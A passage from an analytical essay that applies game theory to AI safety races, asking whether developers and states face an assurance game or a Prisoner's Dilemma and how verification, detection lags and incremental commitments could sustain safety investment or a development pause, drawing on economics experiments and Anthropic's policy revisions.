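| Each developer that skimps adds a harm of 3.5 | 10 | 10.5 | Prisoner's Dilemma |

The fourth row may give the best reason to think that companies, at least, are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Catalini and colleagues argue that a firm deploying AI without proper checks collects the profits while much of the damage falls on other people. Where liability is weak, or the harm is diffuse and slow to appear, the share the firm pays for shrinks towards zero, so it can have little reason to invest even when the total harm to society is huge. In the example, a developer prefers to match a rival that invests only if it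 bears more than 4/7 of the harm.

How much of the harm a developer bears depends on the kind of harm. The victims of AI-assisted fraud are mostly strangers to the company that built the system, whereas an AI system that escaped human control and killed everyone would also kill the company's executives and their families. The same two companies could therefore be in a Prisoner's Dilemma over fraud and an assurance game over extinction. They would need a regulator or a court to address fraud, but mutual confidence might be enough to prevent extinction. Stricter liability could also turn the fraud problem into an assurance game by making companies pay for more of the damage.

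The last row concerns how the harms from different developers combine, which gets less attention. In the original example, one unsafe system does all the damage and a second adds nothing. Safety work is therefore worth 7 to a developer if its rival also does it and nothing otherwise. Economists call this kind of problem interdependent security. A firm's spending on protection is worth less when other firms neglect their own, because the danger can reach it through them.

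Now suppose that each skimping developer adds 3.5 to the harm, as each factory on a river adds its own pollution. When both skimp, the total is still 7. But investing always prevents a harm of 3.5 and always brings a loss of 4 (from the safety work and the change in the lead), so each developer skimps regardless of what it expects the other to do. If each developer added 5 instead, both would invest regardless of what they expected. Trust doesn't matter in either case. With these payoffs, an assurance game requires a harm that one careless developer can cause alone, or at least one where the first careless developer does much more damage than the second adds. Loss of control over a very powerful system seems to be this kind of harm, while job losses and misinformation seem closer to pollution, with each developer adding its own share.

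Safety work may also become cheaper when rivals do it. For example, a developer has to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, from anyone who might steal and misuse them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic says that developers subject to a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to guard against one another in this way. Suppose safety work costs a developer 5 if its rival skimps and 1 if its rival invests. The game is then an assurance game, whereas a constant cost of 5 would make it a Prisoner's Dilemma. But required trust is high, at 8/11, because a developer that invests alone bears the higher cost.

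### Why the answer can change over time

If the harm of 7 represents a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that would harm each developer by 70, the game depends on how likely the developers think the disaster is. Below about 1.4 per cent, the expected harm is smaller than the cost of safety work, and both developers do better if both skimp. Between 1.4 and 5.7 per cent, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 5.7 per cent, they are in an assurance game, and the required trust falls as the risk rises, reaching 2/7 at a risk of 20 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar switch. When the risk is low, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

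Developers could therefore begin in a Prisoner's Dilemma and move into an assurance game as their systems become more dangerous. By then, each might have spent years watching the other skimp on safety, and neither would have a record showing that the other had become willing to invest in it. Developers could also move from an assurance game into a Prisoner's Dilemma if the value of a lead grew faster than the risk.

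Two developers can also disagree about the risk. If A puts it at 20 per cent and B at 3 per cent, A needs only fairly modest confidence in B to invest, but B will skimp regardless. Inspecting B would only confirm to A that B is skimping. A would do better to persuade B that the technology is dangerous, perhaps by sharing the evidence behind its own estimate.

### Companies and states

Katzke and Futerman's argument is weaker when applied to companies. A company does not normally expect its rival to bomb its data centres, and its shareholders might welcome a concentration of power in their own hands. Of the three dangers, only loss of control clearly threatens a company as much as it threatens a state. A state also has to count harm to its whole population, while a company can leave others to bear much of that harm. But a company also has less to lose by falling behind. It loses customers,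 and perhaps its independence, but its country can survive. The value of a lead and the harm from racing are both likely to be smaller for companies, so the comparison does not settle whether they are in a deadlock.

Companies under the same government also have better ways to enforce agreements. Amodei drew this distinction at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation with Demis Hassabis published by the World Economic Forum. He said he preferred Hassabis's slower forecast of progress and wished the world had five to ten years. When the moderator pointed out that he could slow down, Amodei replied that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the contest would be between himself and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out".

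Whether the two American companies could work it out depends on other developers. If a single unsafe system can do all the damage, an agreement between the two achieves little while a third developer is close behind and skimping on safety. The agreement is more useful if the third developer is several years away from building anything dangerous, which is what Amodei hopes to achieve by withholding chips. His confidence therefore applies to a situation in which the least trusted rivals are no longer competing.

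### What the executives said

Hassabis said "I think so", about a pause that every competitor joined, in a different conversation, an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. According to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of a newsletter by Robert Wright, Chang described a pause in the development of bigger models to let regulation and society catch up. Hassabis added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as they approached human-level AI.

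Amodei was not answering that question. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* and Fudenberg and Koh's paper both quote him as saying of a slower pace, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The World Economic Forum's transcript attributes the quote to Hassabis, but speech-recognition software produced the transcript, which carries a warning about errors. Which of them said it makes little difference, since both men said elsewhere in the same session that they would like more time.

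Transformer, a newsletter about AI, describes the executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone. That description fits an assurance game equally well, since cooperating alone is the worst outcome in both.

Chang's question does not distinguish between the games either. A developer in a Prisoner's Dilemma would sincerely advocate a pause that bound everyone, itself included, but would still cheat if it could. To find out which game Hassabis is in, an interviewer would have to ask whether Google DeepMind would keep to a pause if its rivals had definitely stopped and nobody could tell whether DeepMind had. Even then, he could say yes without committing to anything, and a yes would please regulators, employees and the public.

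### What Anthropic has put in writing

A published policy should be better evidence than an interview, because a company that breaks it can expect criticism. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require, and that it included a commitment to pause. Anthropic says the old policy promised to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same. A developer that kept such a promise would be in neither of the two games, because it would invest even if a rival skimped.

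Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that arrangement, and Anthropic cited "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that the company did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer.

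The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. For such AI, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the developer's models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, extensive logging of its internal AI development, and published risk reports with outside review. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

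Anthropic has a further set of commitments that depend on competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still says that these aim to keep the company in line with the industry-wide recommendations in scenarios where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This closely matches how a player in an assurance game behaves.

But a developer in a Prisoner's Dilemma could adopt the same clause. If it doubted that the condition would ever be met, it could promise to match its rivals, then rewrite the policy if the condition were met. Anthropic has always described its policy as a living document and issued four revisions between April and July 2026, which limits how much anyone can infer from a particular version. The reason Anthropic gives for the February change doesn't settle the question either, because it explains why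 investing alone is a bad idea, which is true in both games.

The change also has several explanations. Anthropic may always have been willing to match careful rivals but concluded that it had none. It may have come to value its market position more than it did in 2023. Or the original promise may have been one it would never have kept under pressure. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now think safety promises from any AI company are worthless. That conclusion goes too far, because a willing developer that had lost confidence in its rivals would have made the same change. But a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic has the same evidence as these outsiders, plus whatever it can learn privately, and it cannot rule out the less flattering explanations.

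The most useful evidence would come from a developer that knew its rivals were investing in safety and could skimp on its own. Anthropic's conditional commitments apply only when it can be confident about what its competitors are doing, so they may never be tested as long as developers cannot see each other's safety work. Reliable verification would give willing developers the confidence they lack, and would force an unwilling one to either keep its promise or openly abandon it.

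## How can watching a rival break the deadlock?

Inspection can make a deadlock worse. Suppose developers A and B have both been skimping on safety, and each thinks there is an even chance that the other will invest in it this year. They open their records to each other, and each finds that the other has cut its safety work. Each developer's confidence in the other falls from 50 per cent to almost nothing. The findings are accurate, but they show how each developer behaves when it expects the other to skimp, and A needs to know how B would behave if B expected A to invest.

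The same inspectors could do more good if each developer based its future conduct on their findings. A could announce that it will invest from January but go back to skimping if a check in March shows that B has not invested. B could announce the same plan. If B then skimps, A loses three months of effort instead of a year's, and B keeps its advantage for only three months. Because B gains less by skimping and A risks less by investing, A needs less trust to begin.

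### Required trust when breaches come to light

Let *d* be the detection probability, the chance that a developer that invests discovers in time that its rival is skimping. If it does, it reverts to skimping too. This stops the rival from gaining a lead, so the rival gets 4, as when both skimp. The developer that reverted gets only 3, because it cannot recover the 1 unit it spent on safety work. If the developer doesn't discover the skimping in time, it gets 0 and the rival gets 7, as before. The average payoffs are as follows.

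| This developer's choice | Rival invests | Rival skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 10 | 3*d* |
| Skimp | 7 − 3*d* | 4 |

A developer that assigns probability *p* to its rival's investing should invest when

10*p* + 3*d*(1 − *p*) ≥ (7 − 3*d*)*p* + 4(1 − *p*),

which simplifies to *p* ≥ (4 − 3*d*)/7. With no detection, required trust is 4/7, or 57 per cent, as in the original game. It falls to 36 per cent if half of all breaches come to light in time, and to 14 per cent if all of them do.

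Detection lowers required trust in two ways. It reduces the loss from investing alone, from 4 to 4 − 3*d*. It also raises the gain from matching a rival that invests, from 3 to 3 + 3*d*, because a developer that skimps can no longer count on keeping its lead. Even an unreliable check can make investing the risk-dominant choice, since required trust falls below one half once *d* is above 1/6.

Even when detection is certain, required trust is still 1/7, because the developer has spent 1 unit before it learns anything. If it lost nothing by reverting, it would get 4 after a discovery instead of 3, and required trust would be (4 − 4*d*)/(7 − *d*). This is zero when *d* is 1, so the developer could then try investing without risk. If it lost 3 units by reverting, required trust under certain detection would be 1/3. A developer that has delayed a product and lost customers to its rival is closer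 to that case than one that has only paid some extra salaries.

### Detection in a Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma variant, skimping against an investor yields 12 instead of 7. If the investor detects this, with probability *d*, and stops investing, the skimper gets only 4, so its expected payoff is 12 − 8*d*. Investing against an investor yields 10, which is at least as good as skimping when 10 ≥ 12 − 8*d*, or *d* ≥ 0.25. Catching one breach in four is therefore enough for an equilibrium in which both developers invest. This requires no fine or outside authority, because the only penalty for a breach is that the other developer stops investing.

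But mutual skimping is also still an equilibrium, because against a rival that skimps, investing yields 3*d*, which is at most 3, while skimping yields 4. Once *d* reaches 0.25, the required trust is (4 − 3*d*)/(2 + 5*d*).

| Detection probability | Required trust in the assurance game | Required trust in the Prisoner's Dilemma variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | No amount is enough |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
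| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

At a detection probability of 0.5, the Prisoner's Dilemma variant requires about as much trust as the assurance game does with no checking. The checks give each developer a reason to keep investing while the other invests, so each developer's decision now depends on whether it believes the other will begin.

*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) reports an experiment in which players faced this second problem. Groups of four played a repeated game in which each player could gain in the short run by not cooperating, but the group could sustain cooperation if players stopped cooperating after a breach. In the condition least favourable to cooperation, the players almost never cooperated, although cooperation was an equilibrium. After ten such games, the experimenters let the players chat before each of the next ten,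 and cooperation became almost complete. Chat did not restore cooperation in another version, where the future mattered less and cooperation was only just worth sustaining.

Talk had failed in Charness's one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. It worked for these groups of four because the prospect of a response had already given each player a reason to keep its word. So checking and talking may not be able to replace each other, because checks give players a reason to keep their promises and talking lets them signal when to start cooperating.

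### When a rival can see and follow

In the table with detection, checking helps because a disappointed developer can retreat. Observation can also help by letting a rival follow. Suppose A chooses first and cannot change its mind, and B sees A's choice before making its own. If A invests, B gets 10 by investing and 7 by skimping, so B invests. A can work this out, so it invests and both get 10. B's earlier expectations don't matter, because B no longer has to guess. A only has to be confident that B prefers 10 to 7. In the Prisoner's Dilemma variant, B would respond to A's investment by skimping to get 12, so A would skimp.

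Fudenberg and Koh model this idea as a race between two firms. Each firm advances its technology at the same constant speed until it stops, after which it cannot start again. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and it never falls as that technology advances. Once both firms have stopped, the risk disappears and both keep earning from the technology they have built.

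To decide whether to continue, a firm can imagine that its rival has stopped at the same level of technology. Continuing for another moment raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage, but it also exposes them to the risk of disaster. The firm should continue while the growth rate of profits exceeds the risk, and stop when the risk equals it. Fudenberg and Koh call this stopping point τ^R.

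In one of their illustrations, a firm's prize grows with its technology at a rate of 0.3, and the firm with the better technology gets the larger share. Suppose that for two firms with equal technology, the chance of a larger share adds another 0.5 to that rate, for a total of 0.8. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If time is measured in years, the risk reaches 0.8 after about 3.5 years, which is τ^R.

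Fudenberg and Koh first show that no equilibrium takes the technology past τ^R if each firm sees at once when the other stops. Their proof starts with the case where A has already stopped and B reaches τ^R alone. B's rival really is frozen, so the comparison between profits and risk applies exactly, and B stops immediately. If A stopped well before τ^R, B has even less reason to go on, because they assume that progress is worth no more to a firm, in percentage terms, when its rival is further behind.

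Now suppose both firms are still developing at τ^R. If A stops, B will see this and, as the only firm left, will stop at once too, so A can end the race with the two firms level. If A continues, the best it can hope for is to pull ahead while B stands still, but τ^R is the point at which even that is worth less than stopping. A therefore stops, and B would do the same in A's position. With more than two firms, the same reasoning applies backwards from the last firm, which would stop if left alone, to the one before it, and so on.

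Past τ^R, then, two firms can't be stuck racing merely because each expects the other to race. In the table with detection, developers can still both skimp even when *d* is 1, because a developer that invests alone spends 1 unit before anyone reacts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival reacts instantly, so a firm loses nothing by stopping first and doesn't need to guess whether its rival was about to stop.

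Each firm must be sure that the other will notice if it stops and will then act in its own interest. The result therefore also assumes common knowledge of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing until disaster can be an equilibrium again if news of a stop travels slowly enough, or if a firm has enough doubt that its rival would ever stop.

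A definite stopping point may also come very late. With the numbers above, the chance that disaster strikes before τ^R is about 78 per cent. If the firms could bind each other to a joint plan, they would stop after about one year, when the risk first exceeds the growth of the prize itself, and the chance of disaster would be about 22 per cent. Watching each other is not enough to make both stop then. If one firm did, its rival would carry on until about 2.3 years, because until then the lead is worth more to the rival than the risk. In every equilibrium, at least one firm continues for 1.9 years or more, by which time the chance of disaster is 44 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh chose the values behind these percentages for illustration, not as forecasts. A verification agreement that only lets the firms watch each other can prevent a race that both want to end, but to make them stop earlier,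 while each would still gain by going on alone, it would have to bind them.

### How well do people coordinate without watching?

Economists' standard test of how people behave in situations like the assurance game is the minimum-effort game. Each member of a group chooses a level of effort and pays for it, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone chose. In *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2011), six players each choose an effort from 1 to 7. If all choose 7, each earns $1.65. A player who chooses 1 is sure of $0.75, but one who chooses 7 while somebody else chooses 1 gets only $0.15.

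If players could choose only 1 or 7, choosing 7 would be worthwhile for a player who was at least 40 per cent confident that all five others would do the same. If the five choose independently, the player would need to be about 83 per cent confident in each of them. A player who expects the others to choose 7 does best by choosing 7 too, so nobody has an incentive to cheat. If the group fails to reach 7, it is therefore because someone doubted the others or made a mistake.

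The game comes from *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, a 1990 paper by the economists Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil. Their players often failed to coordinate on the best outcome, and the economists concluded that some players had judged it too risky to try. Deck and Nikiforakis cite two studies in which showing players everyone's choices at the end of each round did not improve the results, and two in which it did. The lack of improvement fits the trap described at the beginning of this discussion, because a player who sees low effort in one round has good reason to choose low effort in the next.

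The amount of trust a game requires seems to matter a great deal. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) describes an experiment by Goeree and Holt in which two players each chose an effort between 110 and 170. Each received the lower of the two efforts minus the cost of their own. When effort cost 0.1 per unit, players coordinated well on 170. When it cost 0.9, they chose 110 about half the time. The required trust for choosing 170 over 110 is 10 per cent in the low-cost version and 90 per cent in the high-cost one. Equilibria alone would not predict the difference in behaviour, because any shared level of effort is an equilibrium in both versions. If people generally respond this way, a verification agreement that lowers required trust should bring more cooperation, even where it leaves the bad equilibrium in place.

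### Does a rival's past record help?

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) compared seeing what a partner had done with hearing what the partner intended to do. Each session had 20 participants, mostly undergraduates, who played ten rounds each of a stag hunt, a Prisoner's Dilemma and a third game, with a new partner every round. In some sessions, one member of each pair learned what the other had done in the previous round with a different partner. In others, one member sent the other a message stating his or her intended action. A control group received neither kind of information.

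| Game | No information | Message from partner | Partner's last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: cooperative choices | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Stag hunt: pairs making the same choice | 51% | 84% | 67% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperative choices | 22% | 40% | 40% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, messages and observation each increased cooperation by a statistically significant amount. In the stag hunt, messages led significantly more pairs to make the same choice and raised players' payoffs, while observation did not significantly improve results over the control group. Each version of the stag hunt had only three sessions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of observation.

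The stag hunt suited talk particularly well because its safe choice paid 55 points whatever the partner did. A player who planned to make that choice had no reason to lie, whereas a developer that plans to skimp does. Players in the Prisoner's Dilemma had a reason to lie similar to the developer's. About half of those who promised to cooperate did so, compared with 63 per cent of those whose partner had just seen that they cooperated in the previous round. Bracht and Feltovich ran a comparable test with a trust game, in which one player can hand money to another, who may then keep it. Letting the first player see the second player's previous decision raised cooperation substantially, while messages had little effect.

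In Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt, players who saw that their partner had cooperated in the previous round cooperated 83 per cent of the time. Of those who saw that their partner had played safe, 56 per cent cooperated, and most would have earned more by playing safe themselves. Partners with such a record cooperated only 41 per cent of the time, so cooperating with them earned about 35 points on average, compared with 55 for playing safe. The record was a useful guide, and a partner's safe play was a reason to expect more of it. Two developers that had skimped for years would both have records like that.

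Seeing past conduct doesn't always help, even when some of it is good. Duffy and Feltovich report that in a public goods experiment by Wilson and Sell, where players decide how much to pay towards something that benefits the whole group, showing players each other's past contributions reduced cooperation, as did letting them talk. Cooperation was about the same with both as with neither.

### Watching while choosing

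Players who see one another's choices only after a round ends can't respond until the next round. Deck and Nikiforakis let players watch one another while they were still choosing. They recruited 180 students at Chapman University in California, who played ten rounds of the minimum-effort game in 30 fixed groups of six. Each round lasted 60 seconds. Players started at an effort of 1 and could raise or lower it as often as they liked, but only their level at the end of the round counted.

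In ten groups, players chose without seeing anyone else's current effort. In another ten, the players formed a ring and each saw the current effort of the two players next to them. In the last ten, each player saw everyone's current effort. Players in all 30 groups learned each member's final choice after every round.

| What players saw while choosing | Groups that reached top effort | Average lowest effort, rounds 6–10 | Average earnings |
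|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 of 10 | 3.3 | $8.59 |
| Two neighbours | 4 of 10 | 4.0 | $10.00 |
| All five others | 8 of 10 | 5.7 | $12.37 |

A player in a group that always chose 7 would have earned $16.50. Players who could see everyone earned significantly more than those who saw nothing, but players who could see only their neighbours did not.

One of the groups with a full view shows how watching can work. In the first round, five of the six players went to 7 within 11 seconds, while the sixth stayed at 1. By the twentieth second, many of the others had begun to come down. The same thing happened in the second and third rounds. In the fourth round, the sixth player went up to 7 after ten seconds, and the group reached the best outcome in every round from then on.

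The five players could keep trying because they were charged for effort only when the minute ended. In terms of the developers' table, detection was almost certain and reverting was free, so they needed hardly any trust to begin. In the first round, groups with a full view wasted an average of 5.1 units of effort in total by exceeding their lowest member's effort, compared with 15.9 for groups with no view, although the lowest effort itself hardly differed. Watching reduced wasted effort first and increased cooperation later.

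Players in a ring found it harder to interpret a neighbour's choice of 7. The neighbour might have chosen it because everyone else had, or to encourage someone further round who was still at 1. Deck and Nikiforakis think this ambiguity is why the partial view failed. In one ring they describe, all six players had reached a high effort, but one reduced his with three seconds left. His two neighbours reacted, then their neighbours, and by the end of the round four players had dropped from 7 to 1. In the second half of the experiment, at least one such late drop occurred in eight of the ten ring groups, compared with two of the ten groups with a full view.

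If each developer inspected only one or two others, they might face the same ambiguity. A developer that was investing could be doing so because its other partners were investing, or because it hoped to persuade them to. One remedy would be to share every inspector's findings with all members of the agreement.

Nobody in the game had a reason to cheat, so it is little help in judging whether watching works when players do have a reason. Deck and Nikiforakis mention some evidence on that. In Friedman and Oprea's continuous-time Prisoner's Dilemma, players earned money throughout and could react at any moment, and cooperation came close to its maximum. A player gains very little by defecting for an instant if the other can respond at once. In *Strategy revision opportunities and collusion*, Embrey, Mengel and Peeters (2018) let pairs of players in repeated games revise their strategies. Cooperation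 rose in games where each player wants to do more when the other does more, but did not change in games where each wants to do less when the other does more. The developers' assurance game is of the first kind.

### Commitments in small steps

The late collapses happened because a player could take back any effort until the last second. Firm commitments would prevent this, but whoever commits fully before the others risks acting alone. A possible compromise is to commit a little at a time. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) suggest that small steps protect contributors from giving more than the rest of the group.

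In the running example, small steps could greatly reduce the trust each developer needs. Suppose the developers divide the year's safety work into ten instalments, each with a tenth of the original payoffs, and see each other's choice after every one. Each plans to invest in the first instalment and to continue only while the other does. This plan yields 10 against a rival with the same plan and 3.6 against one that always skimps, which is only 0.4 less than skimping throughout would yield. Always skimping against a rival with the plan yields 4.3, which is 5.7 less than following the plan. The required trust is therefore 0.4/(0.4 + 5.7), or about 7 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the whole year's work at once.

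The calculation assumes that a tenth of the work brings a tenth of the benefit, which isn't true of some safeguards. Locking nine of ten doors, for example, may not keep a thief out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma variant, the last instalment is also a problem, because each developer would gain by skimping on it. A rival that foresaw this would skimp on the one before, and so on back to the first. In the assurance game, neither developer wants to skimp on the last instalment if the other is investing.

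Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, tested a form of gradual commitment in the minimum-effort game. Before the game, players told each other what they intended to do and became increasingly bound by what they had said. In theory, this leaves the efficient outcome as the only equilibrium, whereas the detection table always keeps the bad one. In the experiment, these players earned significantly more and came closer to the best outcome than players who could only make non-binding promises. For developers, the equivalent might be a series of safety measures that are expensive to undo, with each step conditional on the others having taken the previous one. Each developer would lose the option of reversing its earlier steps but could still refuse to go further.

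### From students to companies

Participants in these experiments earned modest sums, on average about $17 in Deck and Nikiforakis and $25 in Duffy and Feltovich. The small stakes may matter less than they seem to, since multiplying every payoff by a million leaves required trust unchanged. The relative sizes of the payoffs matter more. A player who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 60 cents less than by playing safe and could try again a minute later, whereas a company that fell behind might not get another try. If investing alone and finding out too late would ruin a developer, with a payoff of −20 instead of 0, a detection probability of one half lowers required trust only from 89 per cent to 74 per cent. In the original example, the same probability lowers required trust to 36 per cent.

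The players also knew more than a developer would. They all had the same payoff table and knew that the others had it too. The screen showed them exactly what the others were choosing, and nobody could fake it. A developer has to work out from incomplete evidence whether its rival's safety work is real, and may also wonder whether the rival wants what it says it wants. None of the experiments on watching gave players a reason to worry about both problems at once.

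The groups in the minimum-effort game had only the previous few minutes of play to overcome. Groups with a full view that climbed from their lowest effort to the top did so within three rounds, so a few failures did not trap them. But a few bad rounds with strangers are a much weaker reason for distrust than years of competition with a company whose executives one knows and dislikes.

Companies also have some advantages over students. They can hire lawyers and auditors and negotiate for months, and they have reputations to protect. The experiments can't show whether these advantages outweigh the disadvantages, so the success rates are not reliable predictions for firms. The rates are more useful as a warning about weak schemes. In the groups that could not watch each other choose, every player received a complete and truthful report after each round and nobody could gain by cheating, yet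 half of the groups never reached the top. An agreement that required only a truthful annual report on each developer's safety work would resemble that condition, with the added difficulty that some developers might gain by cheating.

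## How fast, accurate and intrusive must the checking be?

A check helps a developer only if it learns of a breach while it can still respond. The detection lag is the time between a breach and its discovery. The response window is the time left to act before the breach becomes decisive. Suppose inspectors take a year on average to uncover a breach, and the chance of finding one that is still hidden is the same every week. If a rival needs six months to build a decisive lead by cheating, the chance of discovering the breach in time is 1 − *e*^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. If the rival needs only three months, the chance is about 22 per cent.

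In the assurance game, that change raises required trust from 40 per cent to 48 per cent, which may not matter much. In the Prisoner's Dilemma variant, it ends cooperation, because mutual investing is an equilibrium only if the developers catch at least one breach in four. The inspectors work just as well in both cases, but the technology moves faster in the second.

### How late can the news arrive?

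Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long news of a stop can be delayed before two firms that want to end a race no longer can. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops developing, the race cannot continue past a definite point. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that proof of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay that averages 1/ω, where ω is the rate at which proof arrives. Until it arrives, the rival can't tell whether the firm has stopped.

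In their example, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Disaster strikes at rate λ while either firm is developing. The discount rate *r* measures how strongly the firms prefer early profits to late ones. Because λ is greater than α, a firm that knows its rival has stopped will stop too. The table shows what each future is worth per unit of current profit when *r* = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

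| What happens | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 1/*r* | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) | 1.18 |
| One stops and the other never hears | 1/(*r* + λ + β) | 0.74 |

A firm that stops first is exposed until the news arrives. Its own technology stands still, its rival's progress eats into its profits, and disaster can still strike. If the news gets through in time, the rival stops and both firms are safe. With these numbers, stopping first is worth 0.74 + 9.26ω/(ω + 1.35). This is more than the value of racing when

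ω > *r*α/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15.

Below that threshold, racing forever is an equilibrium. If A expects B to race until B learns that A has stopped, A gets more by racing than by stopping, however long the race has lasted. The same is true for B, so neither stops. There are also equilibria in which both firms stop.

If time is measured in years, 1/15 means an average delay of 15 years, which sounds absurdly lenient. Disaster would come first 15 times out of 16. But stopping together is worth so much more than racing that a 1 in 16 chance of reaching it is enough to compensate for the exposure. The technology in the example is also extraordinarily dangerous. If λ were 0.6, the average delay could be no more than seven years. Impatient firms need faster news too, because the benefit of stopping comes later than the cost. (The paper also requires *r* to be greater than α − β, which these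 numbers violate, but the threshold does not depend on it.)

Above the threshold, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but each would prefer to stop second because the second firm's technology keeps improving during the delay while its rival's stays the same. The following comparison of the two positions uses Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

| Average delay | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
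|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 1 year | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 1 month | 9.06 | 9.60 |
| 1 week | 9.77 | 9.90 |

So each firm has a reason to hold out, as in a war of attrition. But while both firms wait, each loses value at about 7.5 a year, or 0.6 a month. With an average delay of one month, stopping second is worth only 0.54 more than stopping first, so neither firm can sensibly wait long for it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when news is fast enough, the expected time the firms continue past the stopping point shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

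### A window that shrinks

Unlike stopping in that model, a pause in AI development would be reversible, so each side would want to know whether the other had secretly started again. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two countries that agree to stop making their AI systems more capable while they continue safety research. One country is six months behind the other. If it secretly resumed development on the first day, it would take 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen systems.

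During the pause, both countries keep installing chips and building data centres, and computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their AI systems stays the same, but a country that cheats later can use more computing power. If the lagging country cheated after 12 months of pause, it would take 8.6 months to catch up. After 24 months, it would take only 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the leading country would have to respond to cheating, even if both countries had complied until then.

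Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances while the other waits gets 3.2 and leaves the other with 0.6, so without monitoring this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If monitors detect the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating is therefore no better on average than pausing if the chance of timely detection is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

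Reaching 32 per cent in a shorter window takes more intensive monitoring, and both countries have to pay for it. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window in months | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. After that, monitors could still deter cheating, but neither country would agree to pay for them. If the price of monitoring were halved, both countries would be willing to pay until month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause is so near its end that development would restart before a country that cheated could catch up, and the game no longer applies. If the price were doubled, the countries would not reach an agreement even at the start.

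These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the price of monitoring without evidence and took other inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The dates change considerably with the inputs. If computing power doubles every three months, support ends at month 10.9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original price the agreement can't begin. The example also assumes that overtaking the leader's frozen systems is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake those systems, but the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level of AI first.

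Mutual racing remains an equilibrium of Gan's game even when monitoring is affordable, so each country must still expect the other to cooperate.

Detection also deters cheating only if the injured country would respond. When Gan replaces his chosen risks with those of the scenario, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat of restarting credible, and the agreement has support from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A very dangerous technology gives both sides more reason to cooperate, but it can also weaken the threat that deters cheating.

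### How often to look

A check can go wrong by missing a breach or by reporting one that did not happen. Missed breaches are the easier problem, because even a chance of being caught that is well below certainty can deter a developer from cheating. But inspections have to continue. If developer A is confident that developer B is complying, A can save money by not inspecting, but if B knows that A isn't inspecting, B does better to cheat.

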